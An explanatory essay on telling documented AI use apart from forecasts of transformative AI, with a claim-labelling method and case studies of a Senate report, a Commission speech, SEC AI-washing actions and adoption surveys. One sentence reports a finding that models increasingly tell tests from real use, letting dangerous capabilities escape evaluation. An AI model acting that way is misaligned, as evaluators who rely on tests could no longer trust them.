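# Documented AI use and projected transformative AI: how to check forecasts and policy arguments

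## Capability, deployment and forecast: the terms and what is in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as drafting a letter, writing software or reading a medical scan. Since the chatbot ChatGPT came out in late 2022, governments, companies and researchers have made many statements about how far AI has spread and how it will affect jobs and output. Some statements describe the present, some predict the future, and many do both. This invented example is typical: "AI is already transforming the workplace and will automate half of office work by 2030."

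That sentence makes several claims, and no single piece of evidence could support them all. "Already" concerns the present, and a well-run survey of firms or workers could support it. "Transforming" is a stronger claim, because people can use a tool every day without working differently or producing more. Supporting it requires comparing similar workplaces with and without AI, or one workplace before and after adopting it. "Half of office work" needs a unit (tasks, hours or jobs) and a rule for what counts as automated. The date needs an estimated rate of change and a reason to expect that rate to continue. A survey that confirms "already" is very weak evidence about 2030, though the wording makes it easy to infer one from the other.

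Figures such as "half of office work" often come from estimates of exposure. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them.

### From a laboratory result to a changed economy

Researchers divide the path from laboratory to economy in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting methods from the US research organisation RAND, separates when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products or workflows, and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research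 tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms adopt the tool en masse. Both divisions are too coarse for checking a particular claim, because much of the confusion is about what happens between the product and the effect, so the table uses eight steps.

| Step | What would document it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test results, with the tasks, the conditions and the success rate | Whether anyone outside the developer can get the system, and whether it copes with untidy real cases |
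| Available product | A release, with its price, terms and permitted customers | Whether anyone buys it |
| Purchase | Contracts, licence counts, company accounts | Whether the staff ever open it |
| Occasional use | Surveys or logs showing who used it at least once in a stated period | How often, and for what |
| Routine use | Logs or time diaries showing hours, tasks and frequency | Whether people depend on the output or check and redo it |
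| Reliance | Procedures or staffing plans that presuppose the system; what happens in an outage | Whether the work is better, faster or cheaper |
| Measured effect | A comparison of output, cost, errors or employment with and without the system | Whether the effect holds in other firms and survives adding up |
| Economy-wide change | National statistics, plus grounds for ruling out other causes | How much further the change will go |

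Several terms apply to these rows. Capability means only what an AI system can do in a test or demonstration. Deployment is the use of a system for real tasks outside a test, and it is called internal deployment when the company that built the system uses it. Adoption is the share of firms, workers or people who use AI at all, by a stated definition and over a stated period, so it belongs with occasional use. Depth of use is how often adopters use AI, for how many tasks, and how much they rely on it. Diffusion is the spread of AI through an economy, including the changes in work that make it useful.

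The first gap, between test and product, is wider than it looks. AI can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on how technologies spread, that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. He also separates capability from reliability, because a system may be able to do a task but fail at it too often for anyone to build a product on it. Tests can also understate what a system can do. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, finds that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a dangerous capability could escape notice in testing.

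The measures in the middle rows are the easiest to mistake for one another, even when the figures are true. Suppose a government department with 10,000 staff buys a licence for each of them. In a given month, 3,000 people open the tool, and 600 use it every working day. The department can truthfully announce that all its staff have AI, that adoption stands at 30%, or that 6% use it daily. If each daily user saves half an hour, the saving comes to 300 hours a day out of 75,000 (at seven and a half hours each), or 0.4% of working time. Real data show a similar spread. Narayanan compares an estimate that 40% of US adults use generative AI with another that its use takes up 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

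US productivity growth has sped up in recent years, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The economist Chad Syverson (2026) points out that the acceleration began while AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and that its start coincided with a burst of business formation and job changing as the pandemic eased. AI investment and business adoption have since grown quickly, so he thinks AI may be contributing now, and the longer the acceleration lasts, the more plausible he finds it that AI is an important driver. Productivity figures alone cannot settle the question because, as a RAND paper explains, labour productivity also rises when the workforce becomes more skilled or experienced, or when firms give workers better equipment of any sort.

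Events do not always follow the order of the rows. An employee who uses a free chatbot skips the purchase. A developer that uses a new model on its own software has reached routine use, and perhaps reliance, with no product on sale. Sarma and colleagues note that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints may keep a capability inside the company for some time. If no survey has yet covered a use, its absence from the surveys is very little evidence that the use is not happening.

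### What "transformative AI" means

The word "transforming" in the invented sentence is related to a specialist term, "transformative AI", which came into wider use through Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He defined it as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the one caused by farming or industrialisation. The definition is based on effects on society, not on whether the system thinks like a person. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, refers to human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. AI that greatly sped up a few sciences might be transformative without being general.

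Karnofsky thought his first definition left much to judgement and added a more detailed one, which any of three things would satisfy:

- AI able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI able to perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

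The second item describes a capability, which a system could demonstrate in a laboratory before any firm had changed how it works. Karnofsky himself says that neither definition strictly implies the other, so readers of a forecast of "transformative AI" need to check which one its author means. In a later note, Open Philanthropy claims only that developments in the coming decades may more or less lock in an impact on that scale, much as the effects of the industrial revolution may have been assured by 1810 although most of them came later. On that reading, transformative AI could arrive when forecast and barely show up in the statistics of the time.

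In ordinary use, "transformative" means far less. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compare four scholarly definitions and find all of them somewhat ambiguous. They also note looser usage in 2018, when the consultancy Deloitte, the Brookings Institution and the White House all described AI as already transforming something. They propose separate levels of transformation. Nuclear weapons irreversibly changed one important domain, warfare and international relations. Electricity changed daily life and many industries, and the industrial revolution changed the course of human welfare as a whole. Open Philanthropy reports that most newcomers to its definition take it to mean a much smaller change than intended, and suspects that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" is partly responsible.

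Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, set the threshold for transformative AI at productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasters often use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Syverson discusses a rise in US productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, about one and a half times, whereas three to five times would mean 4.5 to 7.5 percent. The comparison is rough because economists measure productivity in more than one way, but even if AI caused all of the recent improvement, it would still fall well short of the threshold.

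### Forecast, projection, scenario and target

The claim that AI "will automate half of office work by 2030" could be any of four kinds of statement, and the reader can't tell which from the word "will".

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, with a probability or a date, preferably both. In 2016, for example, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. The event being forecast matters as much as the number. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave 2047 as the median year for a 50% chance of machines that outperform humans at every task. For the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as capability, the median was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap may come from the wording of the questions, since Sarma and colleagues list the gap among the survey's framing effects. Either way, a writer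 who cites 2047 to support a claim about jobs is treating a forecast of capability as a forecast of deployment.

A projection is a result that follows from stated inputs. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published an economic model in which AI raises productivity and displaces workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs, who then have trouble moving into other occupations. The model gives a different path for each of three sets of inputs. Its results show what would happen if the inputs and equations were right, and the inputs are the first thing to check. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which projects when computing power will match quantities derived from the human brain, gave a median date for AGI of around 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, later analysts put newer trend data into models of this type and got central estimates around 2030. Cotra's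 projection is also a forecast, because she attached probabilities to her inputs.

In a scenario, the author supposes that something happens and works out the consequences. In September 2025 the US National Bureau of Economic Research held a conference on transformative AI. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that they asked participants to suspend disbelief, assume that AI at or beyond the level of the brightest human minds exists, and think through what follows for their own field. One of the resulting papers derives a long-run economy in which labour's share of income approaches zero. That conclusion depends on the premise declared in the conference volume, and would read as a prediction if a newspaper quoted it alone. Even specialists can easily lose sight of the premise. The abstract of the research agenda by Brynjolfsson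 and colleagues begins "As we approach Transformative Artificial Intelligence", which presupposes that it will arrive, without giving a date or a probability.

A target is an outcome that someone intends to bring about. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* describes one of the largest, the plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and other investors to put up to $500 billion into data centres over four years through Stargate. A target is evidence only of intention, though a precise sum and date can make it look firmer than most forecasts. The person announcing it also usually gains if others believe it.

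### The dispute

Some critics object that governments are making policy for uses of AI that do not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest version of the argument behind this objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policy interventions nor technical breakthroughs. They point out that past technologies spread slowly, and in his slides Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades, as organisations, laws and habits change. Acting on a capability as if it were already in use can also do harm. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but Narayanan notes that radiology is now on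 course to grow for decades. He also warns that many proposed defences against a future superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments and make society less resilient.

The other side answers that recorded use lags behind capability, so a government that waits for evidence of use will act late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks comes in slowly. They grant that acting early can entrench ineffective measures, and they recommend no particular policy. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, goes further, arguing that transformative effects could emerge within years and that present decisions therefore carry disproportionate weight. Sarma and colleagues add that a dangerous capability, such as carrying out cyberattacks, can do harm long before most firms use the system. They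 would therefore tie security measures to capability and base labour policy on observed effects.

Some of this disagreement disappears once each side specifies which step it is talking about. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. But they also find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

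## Sorting a claim into observation, extrapolation, assumption and aspiration

People who disagree about AI often quote the same documents, which mix different kinds of evidence. One paragraph of a policy paper may state a payroll statistic, a chief executive's prediction and a company's savings target with equal confidence. Sorting these claims means labelling each one as an observation, extrapolation, assumption or aspiration, according to what supports it.

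- An observation is a statement about use or effects that someone has measured and dated, such as a count of the firms that used AI in a given month.
- An extrapolation is a statement about the future that someone obtained by extending a measured trend.
- An assumption is a premise that an author adopts for a model or scenario without measuring or deriving it.
- An aspiration is a target, plan, promise or estimate of potential presented by someone who wants it to come true.

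The four labels describe what supports a claim, while "forecast", "projection", "scenario" and "target" describe the form it takes. Two forecasts can give the same year for the same event even if one extrapolates from ten years of data and the other repeats what a company founder said on a podcast.

### The procedure

1. Split the passage into single claims, each of which could be true or false whatever the others are. Write out the unstated ones as well.
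2. For each claim, note the tense, the subject, the denominator (a share of what?), the date of the evidence and the source.
3. Follow each citation to its root, the place where someone measured, calculated or simply asserted the thing.
4. Label the claim.
5. Find the weakest label on which the conclusion depends.

Here is another invented sentence: "With 40% of hospitals already using AI, the health service will save £2 billion a year by 2030." The adoption figure may be a sound observation, but the £2 billion saving depends on an unstated assumption that hospitals spend less once they use AI.

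Step 2 mostly involves checking small words. "Uses", "is set to use" and "could use" are three different claims. "AI" may cover language models, warehouse robots and ordinary software in one document and only chatbots in another. The 40% could refer to all hospitals or only to those that answered a survey, and a survey published in 2026 may use data from 2024.

Tracing a citation to its source often takes several steps, such as from a speech to a news story, then to a consultancy's summary, and then to the consultancy's model. Readers need to compare the wording at each step because "could" tends to become "will". Ten articles based on the same interview count as one source.

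The last step is to remove the claim and check whether the conclusion still follows. A conclusion that needs every one of its claims is no stronger than the weakest of them, and usually weaker. For example, three independent claims that are each 80% likely have only about a 51% chance of all being true. If several arguments each support the conclusion independently, it is at least as strong as the best argument makes it, and a weak claim in another argument does little harm.

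Many claims are mixtures, and a few rules cover most of them.

- A calculation takes the weakest label among its inputs. An observed workforce multiplied by an assumed rate of job loss is an assumption.
- "The chief executive said that half of these jobs will go" contains an observation, that he said it, and a prediction, which keeps whatever label it would have without the quotation marks.
- A survey of plans is an observation about intentions. As evidence of what firms will later do, it is an aspiration.
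- An extrapolation that changes its subject on the way, say from test scores to jobs, becomes an assumption at the point where the subject changes.
- A test result documents capability. It belongs in a separate column and does not count as an observation of use.

The four labels are rough and can overlap. Every extrapolation, for example, assumes that the trend will continue. Their order from strong to weak is also a rule of thumb. A carefully argued assumption can be stronger than an extrapolation from three data points, and a company with the money in hand and a signed contract may well meet its target. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026), an article on AI agents and robots in the economy, instead separates reported facts, institutional projections, its own calculations and theoretical interpretation, so that readers do not take projections for things that have happened.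 This scheme suits a statistical article, where it matters who made the calculations, but it has no category for promises, which are very common in AI policy papers.

### Nearly 100 million jobs

Almost all of these rules apply to *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report whose subtitle warns that almost 100 million American jobs could disappear within ten years because of AI and automation. The minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee wrote the report for Senator Bernie Sanders, the committee's ranking member. The table labels the main claims in the report's opening pages.

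| Claim | What supports it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Since 1973 productivity has risen by 150%, while real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week | Federal statistics | Observation, though not about AI |
| AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years | A language model's ratings of tasks, combined with employment in 2023 | Assumption |
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | A prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Assumption |
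| AI has the "potential" to automate activities that take 60 to 70% of employees' time | A 2023 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey | Aspiration |
| "Probably none of us will have a job" | A remark by Elon Musk | Aspiration |
| Amazon has laid off 27,000 people since 2022 | A news report | Observation of layoffs |
| Amazon expects AI to reduce its corporate workforce | A message from its chief executive to staff | Aspiration |
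| 40% of corporations plan to downsize because of AI | A World Economic Forum survey | Observation of plans, aspiration as to job cuts |

None of these claims is an extrapolation. The staff did not measure how fast AI has been replacing workers and extend the line.

Some of the labels are open to argument. Amodei's company sells the technology, which might make his prediction an aspiration, but he presented it as a warning. It is labeled an assumption here because the staff use it as a premise without deriving it. Musk's remark is easier to label as aspiration, because the staff themselves report that his pay at Tesla could make him a trillionaire if he succeeds in promoting a million robots and a million robotaxis. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, and its sentence is easy to misread. In the phrase "employees' time today", "today" describes how people now spend their hours, but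 a hurried reader may think it refers to the automation.

Even the wage figure needs to be checked for which workers it covers. The staff refer to "the average American worker", but the series they cite covers production and nonsupervisory employees in private firms.

To get the headline number of 97 million, the staff asked OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 whether AI technology, including automated machines, could automate each of 15,638 tasks within ten years. The tasks covered 774 occupations and came from O*NET, a federal occupational catalogue. The possible ratings were not at all, with a human in the loop, partly or fully. The staff combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones. They then converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced, multiplied that by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up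 the results.

Only the employment figures in that chain are observations. The ratings estimate exposure, and they cover technology nobody has yet built or tested. The conversion matters even more because it turns a score about tasks into a number of people. It assumes that employers will buy the systems, that the systems will work at an acceptable price, and that employers will then cut staff rather than reassign them. For fast-food and counter workers, the result is 3,310,372 jobs, or 89%. The seven digits come from the employment count and make the result look more precise than the 89% can be.

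The staff admit much of this. They write that no one knows exactly what will happen, that the analysis "reflects all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT", and that it represents one potential future, in which corporations push ahead aggressively with what the staff call artificial labour. That makes the analysis a scenario, but the staff head the list of occupations "ChatGPT's prediction", and the subtitle gives the number without the condition that corporations push ahead in this way.

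The passages about companies have a different problem. According to the key findings, Amazon laid off 27,000 people "while telling its staff" that it expected AI to shrink its corporate workforce. Both claims have sources, but "while" suggests that AI had something to do with the layoffs, and that connection has no source. Testing it would take evidence of why Amazon cut the jobs. A later table quotes more of the message, in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also foresees "more people doing other types of jobs" and finds the net effect hard to know, though he still expects a smaller corporate workforce in the next few years.

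The treatment of the health insurer UnitedHealth shows why it is useful to read the whole quotation. In the key findings, the company expects that "AI will direct over half of our calls", and the same sentence mentions buyouts meant to cut at least 30,000 staff. The later table completes the quotation with "to the best resource", which means AI will route the calls, a much smaller job than handling them.

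The same table contains firmer evidence than anything in the headline calculation. Walmart reported that it had automated more than half of its fulfilment-centre volume, twice the share of a year earlier. UPS said it had delivered the same fourth-quarter volume as a year earlier with three million fewer hours of work. These are self-reported observations, but they concern warehouses and parcels, and in the passages quoted neither company separates AI from older automation.

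The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published a criticism within days. Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, compared the number with ordinary turnover. He writes that about 4 to 6 million US jobs end every month, or 480 to 720 million in a decade, so 100 million would be about a fifth of the total or less. The comparison gives a sense of scale but makes his case look stronger than it is, because job separations include people who quit for a better post and whose employers then fill the old one, whereas the staff were counting work that people would no longer do. The figure of 97 million is 57% of the 170 million workers whom Rinehart also mentions.

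Rinehart's point about method is stronger. In a 2019 review of older predictions, he found that a small change in approach between two studies, from the University of Oxford and the accountancy firm PwC, cut the estimated job losses from 47% to 9%. The HELP staff's conversion step has gaps of its own. They give 97 million without a range, so a reader cannot tell how much a different model or task weighting would change it. Rinehart also objects that their calculation does little to show whether adoption would be profitable for firms or how work would shift between tasks.

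The weak label on the 97 million figure matters more for some of the staff's recommendations than for others. Their recommendations include stronger unions, profit-sharing, a 32-hour week and a tax on robots. The case for unions and profit-sharing also rests on wage and profit statistics, whatever a reader thinks those prove. The robot tax is meant to pay for help to workers harmed by AI, and most of the argument for it depends on the 97 million figure.

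### "Already next year"

A claim can move far from its original source before it becomes well known. On 20 May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2025) said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". Now, she said, "we expect this to happen already next year".

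Applying step 2 of the procedure shows that the passage is unclear about who "we" are, what "human reasoning" covers, and how anyone would recognise that AI had approached it. The passage also cites no source for either date.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the statement. According to an Italian news article, L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission replied after about three months that it had drawn on its departments' professional knowledge and on scientific literature. The Commission named four experts: Amodei, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The first three run companies that profit from high expectations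 of AI. The reply also contained a link that pointed to ChatGPT, and the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used a chatbot to write an official document.

The claim therefore rests on a set of expert statements, most of them from interested parties. A date taken from a chief executive who sells AI starts as an aspiration. It becomes an assumption in a Commission president's speech, where her office makes it more prominent but adds no evidence. Bengio does not have the executives' commercial motive, but naming a distinguished scientist is not the same as citing one of his results.

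On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports 73 signatories that day, and Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) reports more than 200 a week later. Kris Shrishak works for the ICCL and signed the letter. Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025) quotes the letter's central charge, that the executives' claims are "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science". The signatories feared that repeating such claims would inflate a speculative bubble and weaken the Commission's ability to regulate the companies that made them.

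Accounts on the critics' side also depart somewhat from the original. Von der Leyen spoke of AI approaching human reasoning. According to the MLex summary, she claimed that AI would reach human-level reasoning, and Combs describes her statement as being about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people. Both Combs and CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* also leave out Bengio, naming only the three executives as the Commission's basis.

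According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in 2026, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The word "approach" does leave room for that distinction. But the reply replaces a claim about 2026 with one about the speed of progress so far, which is much easier to defend.

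Von der Leyen's argument depended little on the date. In the speech, which the transatlantic business group EACCNY reposted, she called for a more flexible EU budget. She complained that the EU allocates 90% of the money from the start, under a plan drawn up in 2019 and 2020, and gave AI as an example of what planners fail to foresee. Removing "next year" would make the example less vivid but leave the argument largely intact. The date would matter more if the Commission had used it to set a spending level or time a law. Shrishak and Birhane see a similar expectation in the Commission's AI Continent plan, which is closer to actual decisions than the speech and anticipates that the next generation of models will bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence.

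*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Europe report, has since quoted the statement on its first page to show how senior politicians now talk, not as evidence of timing. The report's own review of forecasts and technical trends gives 2030 to 2040, or possibly earlier, for systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. A later author who cited the report's first page for "next year" would still be relying on the four names in the Commission's reply.

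### Badly sourced is not the same as false

A weakly sourced claim lacks support, but it can still turn out to be right. This claim was about 2026, so there is now some evidence to check it against.

Negele and colleagues, who reviewed material up to November 2025, report that models had performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematics Olympiad and ranked among the world's best competitive programmers. They also report that models struggled to notice a fourth stripe added to an Adidas logo, and that a model that could sometimes do hours of a junior software engineer's work could not reliably run a small vending-machine business.

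By June 2026 AI companies were claiming solutions to open questions in mathematics, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). More than 150 professors backed a response, the Leiden Declaration, which warned governments in particular not to believe the hype about what the systems can do in mathematics. According to the commentary site Mind Matters, the declaration also says that AI publicity misleads when it treats success on particular mathematical problems as a measure of how well a commercial model reasons in general, which is the kind of change of subject that the mixed-claim rule covers.

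Whether von der Leyen was right therefore depends on what she meant. If approaching human reasoning means nearly matching strong human performance on hard formal problems, AI had arguably done so before 2026, and claims made since then support that view. If it means handling ordinary work as dependably as a competent person, olympiad medals can't settle the question, and the failures recorded in 2025 can't either, since newer models may no longer fail in the same ways.

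The signatories were right about the sourcing. According to CADE's summary of their letter, they also stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. That claim is weaker, because rising test results are empirical data, although inferring human reasoning in general from them takes further argument.

### How a possibility turns into a fact

In a 2007 critique of ethical writing about nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described the mistake of treating an assumption as established, which he called foreshortening the conditional. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about his argument, gives an example. A writer begins with "if molecular nanotechnology is possible", continues "then we need to prepare for an age of global abundance", and treats the second half as a reason to act now. The writer never argues for the "if", and by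 the end of the sentence the reader has stopped noticing it. The call to prepare then makes the technology seem more likely, because a problem that serious people are already working on looks real. Nordmann also objected that attention given to remote futures is not available for developments under way.

The author offers "if P, then Q" and "Q would call for action", and concludes that we should act. The missing premise is P, or at least some probability for it. The subtitle of the HELP report leaves out P, which is that corporations push ahead aggressively and the task ratings translate into lost jobs. The labelling procedure restores P and gives it its own line and label.

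A well-known reply to Nordmann's argument is that a bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even when it is unlikely. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of causing £50 billion of damage. The expected loss is £500 million, so a measure that halves the chance reduces the expected loss by £250 million and is worth buying for £100 million. The reply is sound, but it depends on stating a probability, and it doesn't justify treating a possible outcome as a certain one. If the chance were 0.01%, the same measure would reduce the expected loss by only £2.5 million, far less than it costs.

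Claims in the present tense can go wrong in a related way. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors argue that companies, regulators and ethicists all tend to presume that an AI system does what its maker claims, and so move straight to debating whether it is fair or should be used. The paper describes cases in which the system did not work. Some vendors had given their systems impossible tasks, such as reading criminality from a face. Other systems were badly designed, failed in conditions their builders had not foreseen, or had never had the advertised abilities.

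"AI now screens all applications" contains two claims that need separate labels. The first is that an office has installed the software and runs applications through it, which may be a well-documented observation. The second is that the software picks out the right applications, which needs its own evidence.

Raji and her co-authors also explain why the HELP report, which shows plain distrust of the technology companies, takes much of its evidence from their executives' predictions of what AI will do. A strong claim about AI's powers is as useful to a critic who wants to show that AI is dangerous as it is to a salesman. A critic's hostility to a source is therefore no sign that anyone has checked the source's claims.

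### The line in US securities law

American law on what listed companies may tell investors draws a similar distinction. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors who sue over a forward-looking statement, such as a revenue projection or a plan, generally lose if the company identified it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings. They also lose if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. These protections do not cover statements about present or past facts. In a 2017 case against the software company Quality Systems, a federal appeals court held that a company cannot protect a statement of current fact by joining it to a projection.

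This gives companies a reason to phrase their hopes for AI as expectations. The statements by Amazon, JPMorgan Chase and UnitedHealth that the HELP staff collected all contain the words "we expect".

Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, got into trouble for what it said about an existing product. Presto Voice uses speech recognition to take orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) announced settled charges that Presto had made false and misleading statements about the product. Presto made the statements between November 2021 and May 2023, according to *SEC Enforcement Announces First "AI Washing" Case Against a Public Company* (2025), a post for corporate lawyers. For part of that time, another company owned and operated the speech recognition in every unit Presto had deployed, and Presto did not disclose this.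 The SEC also found that Presto later claimed to have eliminated human order-taking when most orders still needed human help. One provision the SEC applied covers material misstatements in the offer or sale of securities, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025).

Presto had installed a working product in real restaurants, so a survey of AI deployment could have counted every unit correctly. The company's claims were false about whose system it was and how much of the work it did without people. Someone labelling those claims would have had to ask who owned "our AI" and check the depth of use, and might have found the answer only by asking who was listening to orders on the headset.

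The SEC had begun with investment advisers. *Next Generation Compliance*, a guide from the consultancy StoneTurn, reports that in March 2024 the SEC settled with two firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false and misleading statements about how they used AI in their investment processes. Both accepted censures and civil penalties. Those claims, too, were about what the firms were already doing.

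The legal test is narrower than the labelling procedure because it concerns only whether a company misled its investors. A forecast can pass it without any measurements to support it. The 1995 act also does not cover senators, commissioners or think tanks, whose forecasts about AI often reach a wider public than a company's filings.

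## Finding out how much AI is used now

Even a claim about observed AI use has to match what somebody counted. "Half of businesses use AI" could rest on a survey of all firms, a survey of managers at large firms, or a payments company's customer list. These sources can give very different figures, even when each is reported honestly. To compare two percentages, readers need to know the denominator, period and definition of use for each. The table gives the usual ones for seven kinds of evidence.

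| Evidence | Denominator | Usual period | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm survey | Firms, each counted once whatever its size | The last two weeks, or "currently" | Small firms dominate the result, and the person who answers may not know what colleagues use |
| Worker survey | Workers, or all adults | The last week, or "currently" | People differ in what they count as AI and in what they remember |
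| Executive survey | Firms, often weighted by number of staff | "Currently", or a typical week | Executives may feel pressure to report use |
| Payment records | Customers of one card or payments company | A month or a quarter | Free tools are missing, and unused subscriptions count |
| Usage logs | Conversations with one provider's product | The weeks or months sampled | The provider's users are not typical, and their jobs are usually unknown |
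| User counts | Often none; the figure is a number of accounts | A week or a month | One person may have several accounts, and the company chooses what counts as active |
| Public registers | Systems or uses that an agency lists | A year | A tool for three people and a tool for thousands each take one line |

### Why three American surveys gave 18%, 41% and 78%

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three careful estimates of AI use in American workplaces from the end of 2025. The highest was more than four times the lowest.

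The lowest figure, 18%, comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which is conducted every two weeks, and is the share of firms that report using AI in the previous two weeks. The middle figure, 41%, comes from the Real-Time Population Survey and is the share of workers who say they use generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) for their jobs. The highest, 78%, comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives and is the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI, so it includes people who have never used an AI tool themselves.

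Measures of AI adoption can differ widely even when all of them are correct. In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, one employs 910 people and the other nine employ 10 each, for a total of 1,000 workers. The large firm and one of the small ones use AI. That means 20% of firms use AI, but 920 workers, or 92%, are employed at a firm that does. If 405 of those 920 use AI themselves, 40.5% of all workers use it.

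Actual US employment is similarly concentrated in large firms. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but provide 26.6% of the jobs, while firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and provide 56.2% of the jobs. If every one of those large firms used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be under 1% measured by share of firms and 56% measured by share of employment.

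Allen thinks such differences in what the surveys count, and in the mix of firms they sample, are probably the biggest reason for the gap. But weighting alone explains less of it than the invented economy suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's survey by employment for November 2025 to January 2026, which raises the figure from 18% to 32%. That covers 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the executives' 78%. Allen suggests several possible reasons for the other 46: firms answering the Census may think that only substantial use counts, executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, and executives may be under pressure to say they use AI. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

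The 32% raises a second difficulty because it is lower than the 41% of workers who say they use AI. This could not happen if both surveys had counted the same thing, since anyone who uses AI at work works somewhere that uses AI. The surveys do cover somewhat different people; for instance, the Census survey leaves out government offices, while the worker survey includes them. Still, the most likely explanation is that some firms answered "no" even though some of their staff use AI, either because the respondent did not know or because they did not count an employee's occasional chatbot query as use by the business. Allen doubts that hidden use contributes much to the gap, because executives report such high adoption. That argument depends on the executives' figure being right, which the Census Bureau's weighted figure gives some reason to doubt.

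The survey's low response rate is another weakness. The Census Bureau sends each round to about 200,000 businesses, and in late 2025 about 20,000 answered. If firms that use AI respond at a different rate from other firms, the result will be off by an unknown amount.

Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that use AI and the worker survey for the share of people who use it. He treats the executive survey as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work. Both the 78% and the 18% come from good surveys, but writers will be tempted to choose the 78% to make AI look widespread or the 18% to make it look like a fad.

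### Two changes to the Census question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, a think tank that studies the US economy. The Bureau then changed the question to ask whether a firm had used AI "in any of its business functions", and the next figure was 17.3%.

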